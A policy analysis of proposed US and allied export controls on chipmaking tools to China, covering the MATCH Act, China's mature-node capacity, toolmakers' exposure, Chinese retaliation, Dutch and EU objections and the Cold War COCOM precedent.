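If tool controls aim only to keep China from making advanced chips, a fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars is a concern only because officials cannot be sure it isn't also making advanced ones. If the controls also aim to limit China's mature chip capacity, the fab's 28 nm production is itself the target, so better inspections would not help.

A ban on immersion scanners would stop new 7 nm lines but would hardly affect the older nodes that dry scanners can print. Chinese companies are expanding at those nodes too. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) reports strong demand at Chinese contract chipmakers for 300 mm wafers at 90 nm and above. To slow that expansion, the US and its allies would also have to withhold ordinary etchers, deposition tools and dry scanners.

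Even a ban on all 300 mm tools would not cover fabs that use 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. These fabs make many of the chips that manage electrical power. SEMI expects Chinese companies to have 22% of the world's 8-inch capacity in 2026, according to 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！日媒感叹：成熟芯片赛道被中企卷翻了* (2026).

The aims of limiting China's mature chip capacity and slowing its AI hardware overlap in chip packaging. Many AI processors sit on a silicon interposer, a thin layer that connects them to memory, and foundries can make interposers at 65 or 55 nm. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, describes a fast-growing market for this work. A ban on tools for mature chips could therefore hold back Chinese AI hardware a little, but it would leave the existing 65 nm fabs running.

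### The case against dependence on China

The US government set out its concerns about Chinese chips in a case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. The Biden administration opened the case in December 2024, and the Trump administration decided it a year later.

USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) counts more than 100 Chinese industrial plans dealing with chips over 25 years. The last market-share targets that Beijing published were 80% of sales at home and 56% of the international market. USTR argued that Chinese companies could reach such targets only by displacing foreign ones. Buyers would then depend on a country that has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony.

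This argument is about trade and supply rather than what Chinese chips can do. American companies would lose sales, and Beijing could withhold chips that carmakers, hospitals and power grids need.

The second danger is real. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers soon faced shortages. But Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and uses the Chinese plant to package them, so a ban on fab tools would not have prevented the shortage.

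### How fast is China's share growing?

McGuire cites a projection, from a May 2025 article in the journal *China Brief*, that China's share of mature chip production will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, overtaking Taiwan's. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reports an earlier TrendForce forecast of much slower growth, from 29% of mature capacity in 2023 to 33% in 2027, still well behind Taiwan's 42%. The two forecasts differ by five points even for 2023, so they probably count different things. One measures production and the other capacity, and they may treat foreign-owned fabs in China differently.

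The last two rows of the table are a rough check based on newer figures. In May 2026, TrendForce attributed nearly 70% of the growth in 12-inch mature capacity to Chinese foundries. SEMI expects the world's total chipmaking capacity to grow by 5% a year in 2026 and 2027. The rows assume that mature capacity grew by 5% a year from 2023, with 70% of the growth in China.

| Estimate of China's mature share | 2023 | 2027 |
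|---|---|---|
| Projection cited by McGuire | 34% | 47% |
| TrendForce's 2023 forecast | 29% | 33% |
| Rough check, starting from the higher figure | 34% | 40% |
| Rough check, starting from the lower figure | 29% | 36% |

For China's share to rise from 34% to 47% on the same assumptions, the world's mature capacity would have to grow by about 12% a year. That looks high, but the calculation leaves out closures. TSMC and Samsung are cutting mature capacity, which raises China's share even if no Chinese company adds any.

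US controls on advanced chip production may have added to the growth in China's mature chip capacity. 快科技, summarising a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says they encouraged Chinese fabs to turn to mature chips.

### Is there too much capacity?

Analysts usually judge overcapacity by utilisation, the share of a fab's capacity in use. SMIC, for example, divides the wafers it produced in a quarter by its estimated capacity for that quarter. Low utilisation is expensive because a fab's machines lose value whether or not they run. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). A fab with idle machines therefore has good reason to cut prices to win orders, and its competitors may have to follow.

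Hutcheson argues in *The Chip Insider®– China's IC Market Flooding* that this has already happened. He puts worldwide utilisation for mature chips well below 80%, estimates that Chinese fabs could supply almost all of world demand, and describes a glut in China with collapsing prices.

Foundry capacity is tight in late 2026. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, and its gross margin rose to 29.9% from 22% a year earlier. Its figures include some advanced chips, but DIGITIMES's *三星11萬片晶圓代工預定產能轉往DRAM 先進製程產能集中台積電態勢加劇* (2026) reports that the world's main foundries mostly ran above 90%. According to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026), foundry prices rose by 5–15% on average between the first and second quarters. The output cuts at TSMC and Samsung came just as demand grew for power chips, which AI servers use in large numbers.

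High utilisation does not settle the dispute, partly because chip demand is cyclical and a shortage can turn into a glut when new fabs open. A fab can also be full even though no private investor would have built it. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, has persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning its chips sell for less than they cost to make. But *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that Chinese foundries have shown they can fill their fabs, raise prices and make money at mature nodes, largely by selling to Chinese customers.

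The subsidies are large, but the totals do not show how much went to mature chips. The Select Committee estimates that China's main state chip fund, the Big Fund, has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and that the state gave the industry another $73 billion directly between 2014 and 2021. Some of that money paid for advanced chips, and the fund's latest $48 billion is aimed especially at toolmaking.

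People also mean different things by overcapacity. Roy Chun Lee, a Taiwanese trade economist, expects China's drive for self-sufficiency to keep adding surplus industrial capacity and exporting it (Chuang, *China's tech self-sufficiency drive keeps overcapacity in place*, 2026). This view puts more weight on the policy behind a factory than on this year's orders. China's commerce ministry calls overcapacity a pretext for protectionism (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies*, 2026).

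The evidence for a glut is currently weak, but a shortage of capacity elsewhere can increase dependence on China as much as cheap chips do. TrendForce reports that makers of display and camera chips are turning to Chinese foundries because other suppliers are short of capacity.

### Could tariffs, purchasing rules or subsidies do the job?

McGuire told Congress that restricting tools was the only way to stall the growth of China's mature production. His claim is plausible because a fab cannot expand without tools, while other measures mostly affect who buys Chinese chips. But three alternatives are worth comparing with tool controls.

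| Measure | Effect on China's expansion | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff on imported chips | Small | Small, unless it also covers chips inside other goods |
| Ban on federal purchases | Small | Protects the government's own equipment |
| Subsidies for other producers | Indirect | Adds suppliers over several years |
| Ban on 300 mm tools | Large at 28–65 nm, smaller at older nodes | Slows its growth but leaves existing fabs running |

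The United States has charged a tariff on Chinese chips since 2018, and the rate is now 50%. China's mature chip industry has grown anyway, partly because its foundries sell mostly at home. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and American ones 7.8%, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Many Chinese chips then leave the country inside cars, routers and appliances, which a chip tariff does not affect.

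The Section 301 case has not changed this so far. USTR investigated chips inside other products, but its new tariff applies only to chips, similar components and the silicon they are made from. The rate is also zero until 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days before then, and will add it to the existing 50% tariff. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that the delay lets President Trump set the rate as his trade truce with China expires.

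The other tariffs Washington has announced also mostly miss mature chips. The 25% chip tariff of January 2026 covers only certain advanced logic chips (Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In November 2026, USTR proposed a tariff of up to 20% on most Chinese goods because of industrial overcapacity. The proposal is open for comment until 5 January 2027 and has not taken effect (Newsroom America (2026), *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*). 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that the proposal excludes South Korean chips because they fall under a separate tariff law. If the same exception applies to China, the tariff would raise the price of Chinese washing machines, even those with American chips, but not the price of Chinese chips.

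Commerce Secretary Lutnick has also promised a broad chip tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). A tariff on the Chinese chips inside every imported product would be a fairer test of McGuire's claim, but it would be hard to collect because importers often do not know who made each chip.

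Purchasing rules have the same tracing problem. Starting in December 2027, the 2022 law that the MATCH Act cites will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT. The ban could keep Chinese chips out of sensitive government systems, but it is unlikely to slow Chinese expansion. The US government buys only a small share of the world's chips, and the law does not name Hua Hong or most other mature foundries.

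Subsidies address dependence more directly, by paying companies to make the same chips elsewhere. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American chip production but reserved only $2 billion for mature chips. The United States makes about 4% of the world's mature chips, by McGuire's figures. Subsidies would now have to work against the plans of TSMC and Samsung, which are moving to more profitable products.

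McGuire is therefore probably right that tool controls would slow China's expansion more than any of these measures. But a government that mainly wants secure supplies could reduce its dependence on China more by paying for other sources, and it would not need its allies' consent.

### What a ban would mean for chip buyers

Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the growth in 12-inch mature capacity, so a ban that halted their expansion would remove most of the world's planned new supply. Companies elsewhere could buy the tools instead, but building and equipping a fab takes years. Meanwhile, chip buyers would compete for existing capacity, and foundries would have even more power to raise prices.

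The effects of a ban would depend heavily on its timing. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers and industry sources expect the current shortage to last longer than the one that followed the COVID-19 pandemic. A ban in 2027 would probably make the shortage worse. If a glut followed around 2030, a ban at that point would cost buyers much less and might keep some non-Chinese fabs in business.

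A ban would also be least effective at the oldest nodes, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. McGuire thinks a fab could manage with Chinese tools alone at 90 nm and above. Foundries could keep expanding at those nodes, perhaps more slowly and at higher cost, and Chinese toolmakers would gain the orders that foreign companies lost. These toolmakers already raised their share of the home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mainly with tools other than lithography machines. The ban would most restrict 300 mm production between about 65 and 28 nm.

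### Is this still national security?

Mature chips have military uses, but a ban on new tools would do little to deny them to China's armed forces, because existing fabs could supply the country's missile and radio makers even if China never built another. SMIC alone can process the equivalent of more than 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month.

Dependence on Chinese chips is a better security argument, though it applies to some chips more than others. A country has a security problem if it cannot repair its power grid or build military vehicles without Chinese chips, but when its television makers buy cheap Chinese display chips, the result is mostly tougher competition for its own chipmakers. A ban on all 300 mm tools would treat these cases alike. The Export Control Reform Act could support such a ban, since it describes leadership in manufacturing as a requirement of national security. But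 BIS would have to abandon its 2023 position that it did not seek to disrupt existing supply chains for mature chips.

Allied governments have accepted parts of the argument. When the Dutch government announced controls on DUV scanners in March 2023, its aims included avoiding long-term strategic dependence as well as preventing military use, but it restricted only the more advanced immersion models. Japan presented its 2023 controls as a way to prevent military use, and on that basis it is hard to justify banning the sale of a basic cleaning tool to a maker of car chips.

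USTR has since made the economic argument harder to make to allies. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, Japan and the European Union, had unreasonable policies on excess manufacturing capacity. Washington would be asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up tool sales because of Chinese overcapacity just after threatening them with tariffs on similar grounds.

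## What is the case against countrywide controls, and does it hold?

Most objections to the MATCH Act would apply to any countrywide ban, even one that the Netherlands and Japan adopted willingly. Toolmakers would lose sales that help pay for research, their Chinese rivals would gain customers, Chinese fabs might learn to maintain foreign scanners on their own, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding minerals. The Dutch government and the European Union (EU) also object that Washington should not impose a ban on companies outside the United States.

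### How much would toolmakers lose?

Tokyo Electron and Lam Research depend on China more than ASML does:

| Toolmaker | China's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 27% or 33% | 2025 |
| ASML | About 20% | 2026 (forecast) |
| Tokyo Electron | 34% | Year to March 2026 |
| Lam Research | 43% | First quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| Lam Research | Below 30% | 2026 (forecast) |

The Tokyo Electron figure and the higher ASML figure come from TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). The lower ASML figure comes from CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critique of the MATCH Act by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. The two sources may treat service revenue differently. Lam's figures come from The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned $19 billion from China in 2025, according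 to Tom's Hardware.

In July ASML (2026) forecast total 2026 sales of €43–45 billion, which would put its Chinese sales at roughly €9 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that critics of the bill warn up to $9 billion is at risk, far more than the $1–1.5 billion of service revenue usually cited. The larger estimate assumes that ASML would lose nearly all its business in China. That could happen if officials used the bill's powers fully, but the controls that the rewritten House version guarantees would still let ASML sell dry scanners to unlisted mature fabs.

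The estimates for American companies are less useful. The Next Web cites Applied Materials' projection that it would lose $600–710 million in Chinese revenue in fiscal 2026, but this appears to reflect the now-suspended affiliates rule, not the MATCH Act.

A company that loses sales does not have to cut research by the same amount. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Quell reports. Without China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, it would have lost about €2.3 billion in sales. At the gross margin of 55–57% that ASML had forecast, it would have lost about €1.3 billion in gross profit. That is about what it spent on research in the previous quarter, according to ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). ASML could therefore have kept its whole research budget and still made a large profit. A year earlier, when its quarterly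 profit was €2.1 billion, it would have had less profit to absorb the loss.

The toolmakers could also sell some of the same machines elsewhere. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by Gregory Allen using data up to 2024, argues that demand for tools depends on demand for chips, so if fabs in China cannot buy advanced tools, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy them to make the chips instead. Allen quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who told analysts in July 2024 that its sales model used worldwide demand for silicon wafers and had no "specific China element".

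That reply is convincing for ASML at present. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but demand is growing faster than those plans allow. Even TSMC's most advanced chips need immersion scanners for most layers, so other customers could probably buy many of the machines that China could not.

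The argument that toolmakers would recover lost Chinese sales elsewhere is less convincing for tools that mainly serve mature production. Allen notes that companies outside China are reluctant to build mature fabs because they fear Chinese overcapacity. Some Chinese fabs also exist only because the state subsidises them, and nobody would build an unprofitable replacement elsewhere. Toolmakers would therefore permanently lose more sales from a ban on all 300 mm tools than from a ban on immersion scanners.

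A broad ban would threaten Tokyo Electron more than ASML. The rewritten House bill would still restrict Tokyo Electron's sales to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, even though the company does not sell scanners and the bill no longer names the cryogenic etchers it offers. The bill would also threaten some of its income from parts, maintenance and modifications, which came to ¥626 billion worldwide in the year to March 2026. AI demand would offset some of the loss. TrendForce reports that Japan's toolmaking association expects sales of Japanese-made tools to rise by 26% in fiscal 2026 and 13% in fiscal 2027.

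### What American toolmakers want

American toolmakers have long complained that Dutch and Japanese companies face looser rules, so Chinese customers can switch suppliers. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), the MATCH Act is meant to put companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher curbs their American rivals already face. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) also presents the bill as a way to apply controls uniformly.

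Equal rules would help American companies most at fabs they already cannot supply. If the bill stopped Tokyo Electron from selling etchers to SMIC's advanced fabs, for example, Lam would lose nothing, and its competitor would have less money for research.

But under the bill, American companies would also lose sales they can still make. Most obviously, they could lose CXMT as a customer. Even a ban on immersion scanners, which no American company makes, would probably reduce orders for American etchers, because a fab that can't get scanners for a new production line has little use for the other tools. TrendForce expects American toolmakers to gain fairer competition but not more business in China. These toolmakers therefore have good reason to support allied controls that match US ones and to resist new bans on selling to their own customers.

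Unequal rules have also hurt the United States by encouraging American toolmakers to make or ship more of their Chinese orders from places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen compared these companies' sales to China with exports of tools from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times exports in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the early shift was a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. More recently, Chinese customers have asked some suppliers to ship from other countries and remove American citizens from their supply chains.

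Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its benefits. His data support the point about drawbacks, though BIS's December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools has since weakened the incentive to move abroad.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's main public argument against the MATCH Act is that it would speed up China's development of rival technology. Dassen made this argument to reporters in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an inferior Chinese scanner, but after a ban it might have no other choice.

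Allen replies that China decided long before the controls to replace foreign tools. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020, make immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main American controls. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States did not restrict.

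These examples show that selling freely would not persuade Beijing to give up its goal, but controls could still affect how hard Chinese companies pursue it. Allen himself reports that American restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed China's leaders. Fear of controls then led the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers to put more than 800 people to work full-time on replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC.

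The market data are also hard to interpret. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the tools bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts the share at about 15%. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the 2022 controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the controls may have slowed it by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and advice. He also suggests that Chinese fabs may have temporarily needed fewer Chinese tools because they were stockpiling foreign ones.

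If the stockpiling explanation is right, the slowdown is weak evidence about the effects of a countrywide ban, because Chinese fabs could still buy most foreign tools throughout that period. Under a ban, they would eventually use up their stockpiles and order from Chinese toolmakers, which would also gain experience from working with these customers.

How much this matters depends on the tool. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools already meet or nearly meet the standard for advanced production, although they may work more slowly and Chinese companies could not replace every foreign machine immediately. A ban on foreign etchers would therefore send orders to Chinese toolmakers that are nearly ready to fill them.

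In lithography, however, China missed its target of making immersion scanners by 2025, and Benson and Linafelter estimate that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese scanner makers had made no significant progress, lacked motivation and posed no competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

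Fouquet's comment and Dassen's warning can both be right if a ban would create the motivation that is now missing. Both statements also serve ASML's interests, since the company wants investors to think its position is secure and lawmakers to think a ban would endanger it.

@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years of experience in chip lithography, gives an independent reason to believe part of ASML's argument. By this account, Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs, because fabs stay with the machines they know. A Chinese newcomer would face the same barrier as long as ASML kept selling in China. @lithos_graphein therefore rejects estimates that China will make the banned scanners by 2030 and argues that Washington has time to wait.

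John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, expects the opposite. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and push ASML out of the market. Chinese policy partly supports his view. CSIS reports that in December 2025 China began requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The Next Web cites an estimate that this threatens $18 billion of American sales a year. That seems too high, since it is nearly everything the three big American toolmakers earned in China in 2025. But some sales will disappear whether or not Congress acts.

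The requirement already gives Chinese etcher makers a protected market, so an American ban would add less to their incentives than it would have ten years ago. The requirement cannot yet give scanner makers the same protection, because they have so few machines to sell. A ban on immersion scanners would create the strongest new incentive in the field where China is least able to respond quickly. That favours the ban in the near term, but the risk ASML describes becomes more serious over ten years or more.

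### What if ASML's engineers left?

A ban on servicing would make it harder for China to keep its existing machines running. Toolmakers keep staff at fabs full-time to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the foreign tools in advanced Chinese fabs would stop working within a year without this help, but its author doubts that the fabs would come to a halt.

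One reason is that most of the engineers are local. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers directly in China, and toolmakers often use subcontractors there. These people would still live in China after their employers left, and fabs could offer them higher pay to keep doing the same work. Some specialised repairs, however, require engineers from abroad.

Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV scanner needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many tool parts. ChinaTalk found no agreement on the likely effect. It thinks a ban on servicing could do the most damage in lithography, because China has no good replacement for a scanner that breaks down. TrendForce expects a more gradual effect, with higher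 costs, slower expansion and larger stocks of spare parts.

@lithos_graphein makes the most serious argument against ending service. ASML would leave behind about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion. A Chinese toolmaker such as Shanghai Aishengna could then service the machines and take them apart. It could also collect the data they produce, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot see. @lithos_graphein calls this an irreversible catastrophe for Washington, because China could use what it learned to build the machines that the ban was meant to deny it.

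But China already has these scanners, and nothing physically stops a fab from dismantling one today. The main restraint is that the fab could lose ASML's parts and engineers, which it needs for its other machines. A complete ban would remove that restraint, but it would not enable China to make a scanner's parts, which include lenses and mirrors that ASML itself can buy only from Zeiss. A Chinese company could learn a great deal from a scanner and still take many years to reproduce it.

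The claim about machine data is hard to test because its author is anonymous and ASML keeps such data secret. If it is correct, servicing is worth more to Washington than its effect on chip production suggests. Ending servicing would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips within a year or two, but could help China build its own scanners later. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the AI race might accept that tradeoff. @lithos_graphein does not, because he expects the chips China can make with its current scanners to become obsolete.

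The case against countrywide controls is weaker for a licence requirement than for a complete ban. Under a licence requirement, officials could refuse help at SMIC's 7 nm lines but let ASML keep servicing mature fabs, which would preserve some of ASML's contact with the machines. But Chinese engineers who lost their work at one fab could use their knowledge at another, so Chinese companies would still learn something from a partial ban.

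A successful ban on servicing would also reduce the supply of memory chips. Benson and Linafelter point out that CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines and that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. They expect data centres to take 70% of the world's memory chips this year. Losing Chinese output would raise prices further, including for American AI companies. The increase would be largest if the ban worked as intended, and small if Chinese engineers kept the machines running.

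### How might China retaliate?

China's government has condemned the bill repeatedly. In April 2026 its commerce ministry warned that the bill would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, but announced no specific response. In July Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, urged the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

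People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, argues that the bill disregards other countries' sovereignty and will defeat itself as China builds its own chip industry. Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), in another state newspaper, says in its headline that restrictions only make China stronger. Beijing would have little reason to oppose the bill so firmly if it fully believed that, so it probably expects real harm in the short term, whatever it hopes to gain later.

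China's most powerful response would be to restrict mineral exports. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the same month that BIS issued its largest set of new tool controls. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. It later suspended the ban for a year and eased some of the rare earth restrictions, but kept a licensing system that would let it tighten supply again quickly, The Next Web reports.

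The best evidence that such pressure works is the truce in which Washington suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for minerals. China had announced its rare earth controls only ten days after BIS issued the rule, but the truce also covered other disputes, so China may not have been targeting the rule alone.

China could also punish individual companies. In April 2026 its government issued regulations on supply-chain security, which more than 15 agencies help to enforce, and regulations to counter foreign laws that apply outside their own borders. IO+ reports that under decrees adopted this year, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If a Chinese customer's scanner needed repair, ASML might have to break either American law by repairing it or Chinese law by refusing.

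European industry would suffer as well. Benson and Linafelter cite the Nexperia dispute, which eventually shut down Honda plants in Mexico. They argue that the Netherlands would be especially exposed because its manufacturers depend on Chinese materials. Japan has similar worries. Fortune (2024) reports that in 2024 China threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its chip-tool controls, and that Toyota worried Beijing might cut off minerals.

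ChinaTalk suggests that China might retaliate less severely if the controls came from Congress. President Trump could tell President Xi that he had no power to lift them, so China would gain less by pressuring him. The article compares this with the 1979 law that committed the United States to selling arms to Taiwan, which limited what later presidents could bargain away. The comparison is imperfect, because Trump could veto the MATCH Act or enforce it loosely, and Beijing knows that. ChinaTalk accepts that China might retaliate anyway.

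Retaliation therefore looks likely, but its scale is uncertain. Mineral restrictions also have a downside for China, since they encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, much as tool controls encourage Chinese toolmaking. But opening them would take years, and a factory without gallium or rare earths might have to stop within months. Governments that wanted a countrywide ban could lower the risk by building stockpiles first, though the bill's deadline of 150 or 240 days would leave little time for that.

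### Would the ban be an agreement or an order?

Dutch opposition hardened during 2026. In April a foreign ministry spokesperson declined to comment on another country's draft legislation, DigitalToday reported. By November the government had formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). Trade minister Sjoerdsma then told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen, on a visit to Beijing, said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

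Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" on 2 December, alongside French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). He objected that the bill was unilateral and reached beyond American jurisdiction, and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity" with a member state under economic pressure. Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

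The Netherlands has support from much of the EU. At a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed its position, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own companies to protect, because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on equal terms. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that the EU is also preparing for the bill to pass.

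Šefčovič added that Europe's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". That is true only in the narrow sense that most of ASML's sales to restricted Chinese companies seem to have complied with Dutch law. American lawmakers object that Dutch law allowed the sales at all.

Japan's position is harder to establish. Its toolmakers have at least as much at stake, and Hamamoto, who runs a Japanese consultancy, says several earn more than 30% of their revenue in China. But the strongest public opposition has come from Europe. In July TrendForce still considered it an open question whether Japan would be willing to match American company lists and servicing rules.

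Benson and Linafelter argue that neither country could comply easily even if it wanted to. They say both governments need a basis in the Wassenaar Arrangement for new controls, and that a separate agreement on DUV scanners would require slow legislative work. The first claim seems too strong, since both governments tightened their tool controls in 2023 after talks with Washington. The second is more persuasive, especially given a 150-day deadline. BIS has also lost experienced negotiators and cut back staff contact with foreign governments, which would make a quick agreement harder.

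Supporters of the bill reply that Washington has been trying to persuade the Dutch and Japanese since the Biden administration, and that large gaps remain, particularly in servicing. ChinaTalk also argues that the allies have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction over tools shipped from third countries such as Malaysia. It doubts that a dispute over chip tools would do more damage than recent quarrels over Greenland and NATO. That may be right about the alliance as a whole, but Dutch officials, who are better placed than American ones to check what leaves ASML's factories, might still not help to enforce a rule they had fought against.

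If the Netherlands and Japan adopted the same ban under their own laws, the objection to American jurisdiction would disappear, but their economic objections would remain. The Dutch parliament has told American lawmakers that the bill risks undermining the technological lead it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). That argument applies equally to a Dutch ban. Washington would therefore have to do more than respect Dutch sovereignty to win consent. It might need to narrow the ban, allow some servicing or help allies withstand Chinese retaliation.

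## What does the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc show?

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales of strategic goods to communist countries through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members agreed on the rules together, as the Dutch government and the EU now want, and the rules were countrywide, applying to every buyer in a target country. Even so, members approved many civilian sales, and the Soviet Union obtained thousands of Western chipmaking machines.

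### Common lists and unanimous decisions

COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Japan and six other countries joined by 1953. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, COCOM had no treaty and could not punish a member that broke its rules. Its members had probably only promised informally to follow unanimous decisions.

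The committee's members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members would not sell the most sensitive goods on it to a communist country unless the whole committee agreed. They could sell some other goods up to a fixed quantity. For the least sensitive goods, the exporting government only had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958.

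American aid helped keep allies in COCOM at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under US law, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose their aid, though Washington never cut off aid for this reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but allied governments stayed in COCOM because they still found it useful. Japan, for example, could cite the COCOM list if Moscow or Beijing pressed it to sell something sensitive.

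### Exceptions for civilian buyers

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item for civilian use applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked COCOM for an exception, which any member could block. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the results for four years:

| Year | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 |
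| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 137 |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 220 |

COCOM approved 96–99% of the requests it decided. BIS approved 83% of one toolmaker's decided applications to supply SMIC and 89% of another's. COCOM's rate is probably inflated, because governments could drop weak requests before submitting them. Still, its embargo on whole countries was quite permissive in practice.

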